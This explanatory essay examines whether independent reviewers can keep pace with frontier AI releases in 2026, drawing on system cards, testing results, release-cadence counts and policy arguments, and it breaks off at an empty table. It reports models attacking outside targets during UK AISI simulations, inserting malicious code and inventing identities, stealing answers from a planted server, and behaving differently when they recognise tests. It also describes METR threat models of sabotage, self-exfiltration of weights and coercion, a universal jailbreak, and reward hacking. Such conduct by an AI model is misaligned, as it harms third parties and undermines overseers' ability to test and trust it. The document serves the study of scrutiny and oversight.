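# Can independent scrutiny keep pace with frontier AI model releases?

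## What is published with a new model, and who checks it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time of its release. On release day its developer, the company that trained it, usually publishes a document describing what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and what protections are in place. Outside reviewers, who are not employed by the developer, then try to check the model or the developer's claims about it. They include government institutes, nonprofits, academics and journalists. New frontier models now reach them days or weeks apart.

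Four companies released five AI models over three days in the first week of September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of CNBC reporting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that all the companies were speeding up, partly because people were coming back from their summer holidays.

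Outsiders could check a good deal on paper that week, but hands-on checking was harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms, with extra safeguards in Fable against risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI published a long card for Astra and a short summary. Fable 5.1 was open to general use. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI launched Astra to customers in its Daybreak program, which gives vetted organisations access for defensive cybersecurity work. It planned to widen access later, so most people who read Astra's card in its first days could not run the model.

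### The system card and the documents around it

The system card grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a one- or two-page record of a model's intended uses, the data behind it and its accuracy for different groups of people. Their examples were a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments, and the format suits models with a single job. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and the public product is usually a core model combined with filters, monitors and tools. In 2023 OpenAI called its document for GPT-4 a system card, while Anthropic called its document for Claude 2 a model card. The two names still overlap in use, and the documents' contents overlap loosely. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 of these documents, about 476,000 words in all, and found that some focused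 mainly on ability scores and others on safety tests or the decision to release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has all the usual parts, including ability tests that measure useful work. On HealthBench Professional, which tests how well a model helps clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm. OpenAI gave Astra 322 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored about 56%. In another test, OpenAI's security experts had Astra try to attack a widely used web browser without hints. After 29 hours, Astra had produced a working attack on a version that lacked some of the normal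 protections, and twelve hours later it had one for the official release.

Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. In one test, OpenAI set hacking exercises so hard that most attempts fail, and placed a vulnerable server nearby from which a model could steal the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the server in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI adds that Astra's result does not establish that it would respect every boundary in real use.

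The safeguards part covers the protections around the model: training it to refuse harmful requests, automated monitors, account bans, and restricted access to the riskiest abilities. OpenAI calls this part a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which holds further details that could help attackers. The company's leaders used the internal report when they judged the safeguards sufficient for launch.

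The release decision comes last. OpenAI graded Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, "High" for biology and chemistry, and below "High" for the ability to speed up AI research. Those grades come from a separate document, OpenAI's safety framework, which is called the Preparedness Framework. In a safety framework, a developer sets danger thresholds in advance and commits to protections for each. Under OpenAI's, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. OpenAI must apply safeguards to a Critical model even when only its own staff use it.

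A risk report is a developer's periodic statement of the risk from all its models, published on its own schedule. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards at length, refers readers to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report as well as the system card, which runs to more than 200 pages. Anyone who wanted Anthropic's full safety case for Fable 5.1 therefore had to combine the September card, the August report and a framework older than both.

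### Reading, testing and inspecting

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) uses "external scrutiny" to mean any involvement of outsiders in producing information about a model's risks, including auditing, academic research and red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its faults). The term is too broad for questions about speed, because a reviewer may work from documents, from the model or from inside the company, and these three kinds of review require different people and different amounts of time.

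Academics, analysts and journalists do most of the reading. They need only the published text to find gaps, contradictions and claims that go beyond the evidence. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary, reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The full card gives the counts, 34 against 73. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of those tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. The summary omits this, although a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. To address this concern, OpenAI reports in the card that the drop in flags was about 57% after it excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness. Readers can judge whether that response is sensible, but someone has to run the model to check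 the 57% figure.

Outside testers include the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage. They need access to the model before release, often with some safeguards off, and preferably a view of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This access lets them produce evidence the developer does not have. UK AISI put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after outside targets, in some cases by slipping malicious code into open-source software or inventing identities to win developers' trust. When UK AISI said more clearly that the internet was off limits, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's own testing had found no attacks on the planted server. The difference between these results is a strong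 argument for having more than one group design the tests.

This evidence still comes from a simulation. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the setting might be fake, and UK AISI could not yet tell how much that influenced what Astra did. Testers can also examine only what they are given. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

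Reading a model's card and testing the model can still leave some questions open. Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra for OpenAI's card and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's experts describe a working attack on the official release of a browser. The results may differ because OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular worked without public internet access. OpenAI has good reason to withhold the product names and configurations, as it has done, since the flaws may remain unpatched. But an outsider would need to see the company's records to reconcile the two results.

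Inspecting the developer means examining those records, along with staff, security and internal decisions. This can be done by auditors, regulators or an embedded assessor, an outsider with continuing access inside the company, like a resident bank examiner. Much of Astra's card can be checked only this way. OpenAI writes that it encrypted the model's files, that it paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards, and that it is fairly confident it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training. The last claim is important because a model rewarded for clean-looking reasoning may learn to hide its other reasoning. Reading the published documents would not show whether the claim is true, and testing the finished model would give indirect evidence at best.

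Inspection has a poor record where the inspectors are weak. Enron's auditors had access to the company's accounts but failed to uncover and report the fraud. Anderljung and colleagues attribute this to dependence on management, incentives not to criticise, box-ticking standards, and a lack of expertise and resources in the committee overseeing the audit. An inspector who confirms that a company followed its procedures also learns little about how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested.

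### What it means to keep pace

Reviewers can be on time in three senses. They can finish before release, while the developer can still delay or change the model. They can finish before the next model replaces it, while people still use the model they reviewed. Or they can finish before harm could occur, and when that is depends only partly on the release date, and also on who has access to the model and what it can do.

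Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Mowshowitz's review of it was out by 10 September, when Campsie and colleagues linked to it. The review was late by the first measure, as any review of a document published on release day must be. It was early enough by the second, because the nearest thing to a replacement, Claude Opus 5.5, came out later in the month. Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on most work, according to *Last Week in AI #345* (2026). The review was late by the third measure, because the public had been able to use Fable 5.1 for days before the review appeared.

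A review can also finish before release but after the danger has begun. OpenAI's staff were using Astra before its launch. The company had already tightened its controls on training and testing after its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI traces that attack to hard problems in a hacking benchmark. A model that can carry out such attacks poses a risk as soon as its developer first runs it with tools, so a tester who reports just before release may be weeks late.

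System cards also change after publication. On 9 September OpenAI revised the alignment section of Astra's card, adding more about the limits of its tests. On 22 September it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, which were wrong because of a misconfigured run, and added an appendix on two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anyone who reviewed Astra's card in its first week therefore read a version that has since changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the June predecessor of Fable 5.1, lists corrections dated two days after release, most of them trivial. But OpenAI made Sol and Luna with the same types of data and training as Astra, so a review of one model partly applies to related models and rarely loses all its value when that model is replaced.

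### The ASPIRE conditions

Much of the current argument goes back to a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, most of whom were then at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They listed six conditions for useful outside scrutiny, known as ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality, independence, resources and expertise.

The paper calls for access that goes far beyond a chat window. Reviewers may need to retrain the model slightly to bring out hidden abilities, try a version without safety training, compare it with earlier models, and know something about its training data. Each of these raises the chance that the model or its secrets leak, so the paper favours controlled access through a cloud interface. It also calls for a searching attitude, which means looking for unknown faults, because standard benchmarks become outdated and companies can game them, as Volkswagen gamed emissions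 tests by building cars that met the limits only under test. UK AISI's exercise with the open internet connection, which it based on recent cases of models attacking real software projects, is the kind of work the paper recommends.

A review's independence depends on who controls four things: who does the reviewing and who pays them, what they examine and how, what they may see, and what happens to the results. A developer that controls what reviewers may see has a veto in practice. The outside findings on Astra appear in OpenAI's own card, so OpenAI controls at least how they are presented. Anderljung and colleagues think no single team can have all the expertise needed, and note that in biosecurity only a few government bodies may have the relevant knowledge.

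They acknowledge that outsiders will probably still miss some important risks and that a clean report can create false confidence. They add that scrutiny has an effect only if it changes decisions, and that regulators and the public may need more leverage than they have to make that happen.

The paper's recommendations on proportionality and resources are hard to reconcile with the pace of releases. It says scrutiny should grow with a model's abilities, its novelty and the number of people it will affect, much as aviation regulators examine a new aircraft more closely than a modified one. It also says reviewers should have enough money, computing power and time, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case of certification rushed to match a competitor's schedule. It asked for at least six months of outside scrutiny or red-teaming before deployment, and more for riskier models; GPT-4 had gone through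 six months of evaluation. Apollo had three days with Astra, OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. It concluded that, because the time was so short and the model so aware of being tested, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Six months would have given a better answer, but by 2026 models stayed at the frontier for less time than that, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5.

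## Four views of the problem

Most people in this debate agree that outsiders should check frontier models and that the checkers are under strain. They disagree about what causes the strain, and so about what to do. Four positions recur, and some people hold two or three of them together. Most disputes are about particular premises.

### Releases are outrunning the checks

The most pessimistic view is that outside checking is becoming a formality. Companies still publish system cards and give testers access, but testers examine each new model less thoroughly than the last. This view rests on three premises: models come out faster than they used to, each one brings more to check, and reviewers' time and staff have not grown to match. Some testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. If all three premises hold,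 a tester's name in a system card means very little, because the tester had no real chance of finding a fault.

Checking can fall short in this way even when the tester is strong. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes UK AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in which the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of dangerous requests. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside red-teaming campaign had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious case. The fix may well have worked, but UK AISI could not properly test that version, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account.

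Models may also be getting harder to interpret. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. When the person seemed to work at an AI company, the models answered more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The differences were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so testers have lost one way of noticing when a model changes its behaviour.

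Some people also expect system cards to get worse, partly because of haste. As models become more capable, readers will have less time to study a card before the model can do serious damage. Cards will also rely more on private information. AI is speeding up research inside the companies, which gives them more technical secrets, and competition and the risk of theft give them more reason to guard those secrets. Readers will therefore find more claims whose support nobody outside the company can see.

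The pessimists worry most about the incentive to mislead. If models become more dangerous, a company that wants to call the danger low must stretch the evidence further each time. Candour also becomes riskier, since a government that read a frightening card might step in and slow the company down. The company would have similar reasons to hide the danger from foreign governments, the public and even its own employees. The cards could also mislead without anyone lying, because most of a company's staff could sincerely believe a model safe on flimsy evidence. Outside critics who expose the flaws in that evidence are one protection against this mistake.

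Two mundane causes may add to the decline. A developer short of time may test an earlier version of the model than the one it ships. AI will also write more of the text in the cards, which is risky when its drafts are only just good enough to use. Nobody will rely on drafts that are obviously bad, and relying on good ones will be fine.

Some pressures favor closer scrutiny and better cards. AI can rerun experiments and read far more test transcripts than people can. Companies may put more effort into cards as more depends on them, and governments and rivals will have stronger reasons to read them closely. The pessimists accept all this but expect these pressures to be too weak. That is a forecast, and a run of better cards would count against it.

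Critics can also reject the premise that releases are speeding up. In *Model release exhaustion*, Tunguz counted the major labs' releases from November 2025 onwards and found that the monthly rate was flat, with large steps in ability about three and a half months apart. On those figures, a reviewer who skipped the minor models would have a few months for each important one, and the crowded first week of September would look more like a coincidence than a trend.

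### Long documents are a gain

Defenders of long system cards argue that the cards make public what only the developer could easily know about its model, such as what went wrong in training or how the model behaved when the company's own staff used it. No single reader has to get through the whole document. A virologist can read the pages on biology while a security researcher reads those on hacking, and when either publicises a fault, everyone learns of it. If readers divide the work this way, an extra hundred pages adds little work for the public and offers more places to catch a mistake.

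Something like this happened with Claude Fable 5, whose card ran to 319 pages. Within days of the release, a reader named Jonathon Ready picked out a passage in which Anthropic disclosed that it was limiting how well the model helps build frontier language models. Anthropic's reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, shared the passage under the headline "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". Developers who use Claude to build AI systems, to whom the limit obviously mattered, could learn about it from a blog post without opening the card.

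Ajeya Cotra goes further and complains that the documents contain too little. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and investigates their developers' safety claims, but writes here in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developer intends, outsiders can hardly tell whether training gave it good aims or taught it to pass the tests. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence, and to publish enough of it that other scientists can reach their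 own conclusions.

Cotra expects publication to have several benefits. Companies would learn from one another's safety work, which is hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Researchers at AI companies already read competitors' cards for practical ideas about training and monitoring, but usually find too little detail to copy. Publication would also bring in scientists who could suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from going faster. They would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed. Readers could also scrutinize the evaluators, because seeing the evidence and methods would help them tell a hard-hitting investigation from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that there are limits. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explains how its staff worked but leaves out their prompts and code.

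The defence applies even to bad system cards. If critics go after only what they can read, a company that publishes a sloppy card is criticised while one that publishes nothing is not, and the more open company learns to publish less. People who expect system cards to get worse also make this point, although they want outsiders to criticise the cards harder. They propose that a critic who faults a company for an error it has admitted should also name the rivals that have not said whether they made the same error. This would give the leading developer less reason to stop disclosing, which is the outcome they fear most.

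Opponents doubt that readers can scrutinize models from published text. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Others object that the published text is incomplete. After going through 120 pages of statistics and methodology, nostalgebraist could defend the conclusions only by supposing that the developer had further reasons it had not written down (*nostalgebraist's shortform*). Tang, who helped to set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that outsiders cannot confirm that the system tested was the one in use, or that the test transcripts are complete. Results are also hard to compare because, as Campsie and colleagues note, companies may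 run the same benchmark with different tools and settings.

Chiodo's objection is an argument against longer documents, while the others are arguments against documents that omit evidence readers need. Cotra agrees that documents should include this evidence.

### Release day is the wrong moment

Some outside testers think that checking a model just before its release is too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this case in January 2025, although METR had done pre-release testing. Checks before sale make sense for cars, toys and medical devices because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company.

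METR describes three ways this could happen. Someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and use them without any of the developer's safeguards. Employees could misuse the model in secret. Or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly while it was still being trained. It might sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company's computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. A test just before release would come too late to prevent any of these.

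Theft is harder to undo than the other two dangers. A company can withdraw a public model or tell its staff to stop using an internal one. But once a model's weights exist, somebody can steal them, even if the company never trains or runs the model again. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where society demands strict security long before anyone uses the product. It wants developers to forecast their next models' abilities, test for dangerous ones before staff use a model widely, and secure and monitor models from the start. It also asks them to publish their policies for unreleased models, with stronger protection for whistleblowers so that outsiders can trust those policies are being followed.

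A few months later, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo (2025) took up the same concern in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They expect developers to use the most advanced future systems inside their own companies first, which would make internal use a main source of both the benefits and the risks. Outsiders already learn of some internal use late. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten on a US executive order that created a review period for new models. Kasten called the period a reasonable compromise but thought that what the government learns about internal use mattered more. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it.

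By July 2026, people who held this view could point to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive and one of Stix's co-authors, wrote on X that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reported. He argued that a clever model with bad aims will already do damage during training or in the company's own tests. The attack fits that argument, but one incident does not show what share of the total danger arises before release.

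In *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, a 2025 post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that release deadlines also lead to poor work. Companies are already in a great rush when they launch a model, so staff will finish anything that blocks the launch by the deadline, however badly. Greenblatt adds that rules centred on release encourage people to treat everything before it as safe, even people who know better. Such rules also fit poorly with models that a company keeps for itself, which outsiders would most need to know about if they became far more capable than the public ones.

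Greenblatt would prefer reports on a regular schedule, perhaps every quarter. A quarterly report may arrive after a new model is already in use, so readers have to treat results from an older model as evidence about a newer one. Greenblatt acknowledges that this assumes gradual progress and a margin of safety, with safeguards strong enough for whatever companies might train in the next several months. If AI research suddenly sped up, that margin would disappear.

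The disputed premise is that most of the danger comes before release. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI evidently see a good deal of danger after it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 these leaders were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry polices its brokers. Such a body would make most sense if wide access to a model creates large dangers that a test can catch. In its footnotes, METR calls pre-release testing probably necessary and agrees that it can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by customers or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. The remaining dispute is over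 how much of the effort should go into the last check before launch.

### The pace itself must change

Another group thinks that better timing and better documents will not be enough while companies move at their present speed. Careful testing takes time, its methods are still immature, and it will take time to train new reviewers and invent new methods. But developers can decide tomorrow to train or release more slowly. The group therefore concludes that if scrutiny matters and cannot speed up quickly, the companies have to slow down.

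Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this case. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, he urged the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly, with outside evaluators inside the companies to confirm that it was doing so, Krywko reports. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Cotra wants companies to keep doing this on their own when they need to, but expects that in the longer run shared technical standards will be necessary and will have to be enforced across the industry and across borders.

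"Slowing down" can mean delaying a model's launch or slowing its development. A waiting period between the end of training and the launch gives testers more time with the finished model, but the company can keep using that model internally and training its successor. Slower development also leaves more time for checks during training and internal use. Anyone who agrees with Hobbhahn about where the harm begins therefore has little reason to be satisfied with a waiting period alone.

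Dean Ball, who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, makes an economic argument against delay. In a June 2026 passage quoted by Willison (2026), he criticises US government limits on who may use new models. Training a frontier model is enormously expensive, and the developer earns much of that money back in the few months when the model is widely available and still among the best. Then competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay therefore shortens the period in which the developer can recover much of the training cost. If that period lasted four months, a one-month delay would use up a quarter of it.

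Ball adds that the companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world. He argues that nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve about a hundred customers the government chose. His objection applies much more to lasting restrictions on access than to a short wait before a general release.

Ball has a stake in the matter. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he was leaving a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, to build a team at OpenAI that would shape its policy on frontier AI. His argument still deserves an answer, because developers' incentives affect whether they will accept any delay. He rejects a premise that advocates of a slower pace often leave unstated, that developers can bear the cost. His argument does not refute the claim that reviewers would do better work with more time.

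The size of that cost should depend on who has to wait. If a rule delays only one company, its rivals still release their next models on schedule, and the company loses part of its time in the lead. If every frontier developer waits equally long, all their releases move back together, and each developer keeps roughly the same number of profitable months. They would still have to finance their training costs for longer, and a developer not covered by the rule would gain on all of them. Ball's calculation is therefore strongest as an argument against a delay that only one company or country adopts.

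### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements depend on things people can count. Reviewers are falling behind only if the number of models and pages to check is growing faster than the time and staff available. A flat release rate would weaken the pessimists' case, though the work could still increase if each new model had more abilities to test.

The defence of long system cards depends on whether enough qualified people read the parts they can judge and catch errors that matter. If readers miss such errors, the cards may be too long to get through, or they may lack the evidence that would expose the errors. Shorter summaries would help with the length but would leave out even more evidence.

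It is harder to establish how much harm can happen before release, because companies hold most of the records of how their models behave in internal use. The amount of harm possible in that period affects how much an extra month of testing before launch could improve safety. The benefit also depends on how companies respond to bad results. If a tester finds a serious fault in time but the company launches the model unchanged, neither a longer model card nor an earlier test would have protected anyone. Companies' willingness to act may depend on what they would lose by waiting a few weeks and whether their competitors would wait too.

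## How often models are released and how long their documents are

The major AI developers together released a flagship model every 38 days on average in 2023 and every 8 days in the first half of 2026. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, calculated these averages from 67 text and reasoning models released between March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4, and mid-July 2026. The count covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It excludes image and video models and treats models that a company launched on the same day as one release.

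### The industry's pace and each company's pace

The gaps for any single company are much longer. The table gives Segreto's average gaps in days, plus a row that combines Anthropic and OpenAI.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven developers | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI together | about 55 | about 27 | about 16 |

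As more developers release models, the industry's average time between releases falls, even if no developer speeds up. If each developer releases a model every 60 days, three developers together average one every 20 days, and six average one every 10. The industry's release rate is the sum of the developers' rates. Anthropic's gap of 29 days is a rate of 1/29 of a release per day and OpenAI's gap of 35 days is a rate of 1/35, so together they release a model about every 16 days.

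Segreto attributes the industry's short gap between releases largely to this effect. That explains why the gap is short, since no single company comes close to a release every eight days. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the gap shrank. Between 2024 and 2026, the combined gap for Anthropic and OpenAI shrank by a factor of 3.4, while the gap for all seven developers shrank by a factor of 3.6. The two companies therefore account for about half of the added releases, and both were already releasing models at the start of the period. This is a rough estimate because each company's yearly average is based on a handful of release dates.

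A reviewer who tries to cover every major developer has about eight days between flagship releases, while one who follows only Anthropic has about a month.

### What counts as a release

Some of the acceleration comes from a change in how companies package their work. Segreto notes that developers used to save improvements for an annual flagship and now ship them in point releases, smaller updates such as a step from version 5 to 5.1. Because a company can make that switch only once, Segreto doubts that the gaps between releases will keep halving, although a simple extrapolation gives one release a day across the industry by about 2030.

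SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), which tries to leave out point releases, counts 44 major models from five developers between early 2023 and June 2026: 13 from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI, 8 from Google, 7 from Meta and 5 from DeepSeek. In the last twelve months of that period, Anthropic released six models, or one every 61 days, and OpenAI released five, or one every 73 days. Those gaps are about twice as long as Segreto's. Even by this count, Anthropic roughly tripled its yearly rate and OpenAI more than doubled its own. Google's rate was flat until a burst in spring 2026, and DeepSeek's was steady.

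Major models are hard to distinguish from point releases. SwiftAlerts counts GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as major versions, but a stricter count might exclude both. Meta's release record also changed quickly. Segreto and SwiftAlerts both report that Meta had released no frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection of model summaries, lists three Meta models from August and September 2026 alone.

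Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) gives the widest count of releases but also the weakest, because software compiled it from public web pages and nobody at the company checked it. It lists 21 releases from ten developers in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025, and another 55 in the first seven months of 2026, a rate of about 94 a year. By this count, releases grew by about half in 2025 and are on pace to grow by only about an eighth in 2026.

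That looks inconsistent with Segreto's figures, in which the gap nearly halved between 2025 and 2026. It fits better with Tunguz's finding that the monthly rate has been flat since November 2025. All three could be right if the pace jumped late in 2025 and then levelled off, because the slower months earlier in 2025 would lower that year's average. In that case reviewers' load, measured by the number of models, rose sharply about a year ago and has grown more slowly since.

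A reviewer could also examine only the models that take the lead. Keenable identifies 27 models that took the outright lead on a combined index of benchmark scores. At the end of 2024, the last five of these had arrived an average of 147 days apart. The average gap had fallen to 16 days a year later, then risen to 28 days by July 2026. Keenable counts even narrow leads, which may explain why the recent gaps are so much shorter than the three and a half months Tunguz found between large steps in ability.

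None of these counts is academic research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* comes from a research institute, but it measures how fast models improve rather than how often they are released. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, one of them designed to stop frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The distinction also matters for reviewers, because if a company splits one large improvement into three releases, they face three deadlines but have roughly the same amount of new ability to examine.

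### Summer and autumn 2026

Anthropic's cards suggest that few releases bring a large step in capability. Its cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Opus 5 (24 July) and Fable 5.1 (1 September) are dated an average of 24 days apart. Anthropic presented only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, released twelve weeks apart, as advancing its frontier. It wrote that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and that Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier set by Anthropic's larger models.

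From September to November, Anthropic and OpenAI had eight launches between them.

| Date (2026) | Developer | Models | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Mythos 5.1 | One shared card |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Own card |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Appendix to Astra's card |
| September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Own card |
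| September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Own card |
| October | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own card |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | One shared card |
| November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Card published with the model |

The months for the 5.5 models come from Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), which summarises each card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives the exact date in November, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* refers readers to that model's card. There are fewer documents than models because companies often describe related models together.

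Smaller models still need checking, though less of it. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's biological and chemical abilities, skipping the trials with human experts, because the model was not at the frontier. But Anthropic warns that a less capable model can also behave in ways its developer did not intend. It had already judged Sonnet 5 a higher alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models, though still a very low one. A reviewer who skips every minor release will miss such changes in risk.

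### Page counts

Anthropic's documents grew fastest. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, counts six pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and puts the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview at more than 200 pages. The cards in between lengthened fairly steadily. Two of the figures below come from *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* and *Why Claude Opus 4.7 System Card is 232 Pages*.

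| Developer | Model | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 122 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 147 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 |
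| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 31.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | More than 71 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | 17 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | April 2025 | 14.5 |

Newer models do not always have longer documents. Fable 5.1 is more capable than Fable 5, but its card is a third shorter and the same length as the card for Opus 4.6, published seven months earlier. OpenAI's documents have grown since 2020, when the one for GPT-3 was one page long. The section on dangerous capabilities in Astra's card begins on page 71.

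The length of these documents already varied widely between developers in 2025. The figures for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and the Claude 4 models come from *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's card was more than eight times as long as Meta's. Anthropic devoted 36 pages to the most severe risks, such as help with weapons, while OpenAI devoted 16, Google 8 and Meta 1. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for help with chemical, biological and other weapons, but gave no numbers.

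Longer cards did not necessarily give more space to external testing. The Future of Life Institute counted five pages on it in OpenAI's card for o3 and two in Anthropic's, which was nearly four times as long. It counted half a page for Google.

A card's length is also a poor measure of how much a company publishes in total. Google put further results on Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability to evade oversight in a separate 45-page paper, and Anthropic described its protections for Claude Opus 4 in a separate 25-page report. A company can shorten its card by moving material to other documents without reducing the amount there is to read.

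### What fills the pages

The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 147 pages long, and 65 of those pages (44%) were on alignment. Of the alignment pages, 26 covered white-box tests, in which researchers examine the activity inside a model as well as its answers. No other section of the card was as long as those 26 pages. The tests of catastrophic risk that Anthropic runs under its safety framework took up 25 pages, and cybersecurity took up 14.

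The contents lists of the two Fable cards give page ranges, which allow a comparison of section lengths. The Sonnet 4.5 card has separate sections on honesty and on reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a high score). The table counts these sections under alignment, where the Fable cards cover most of the same topics.

| Pages on | Sonnet 4.5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
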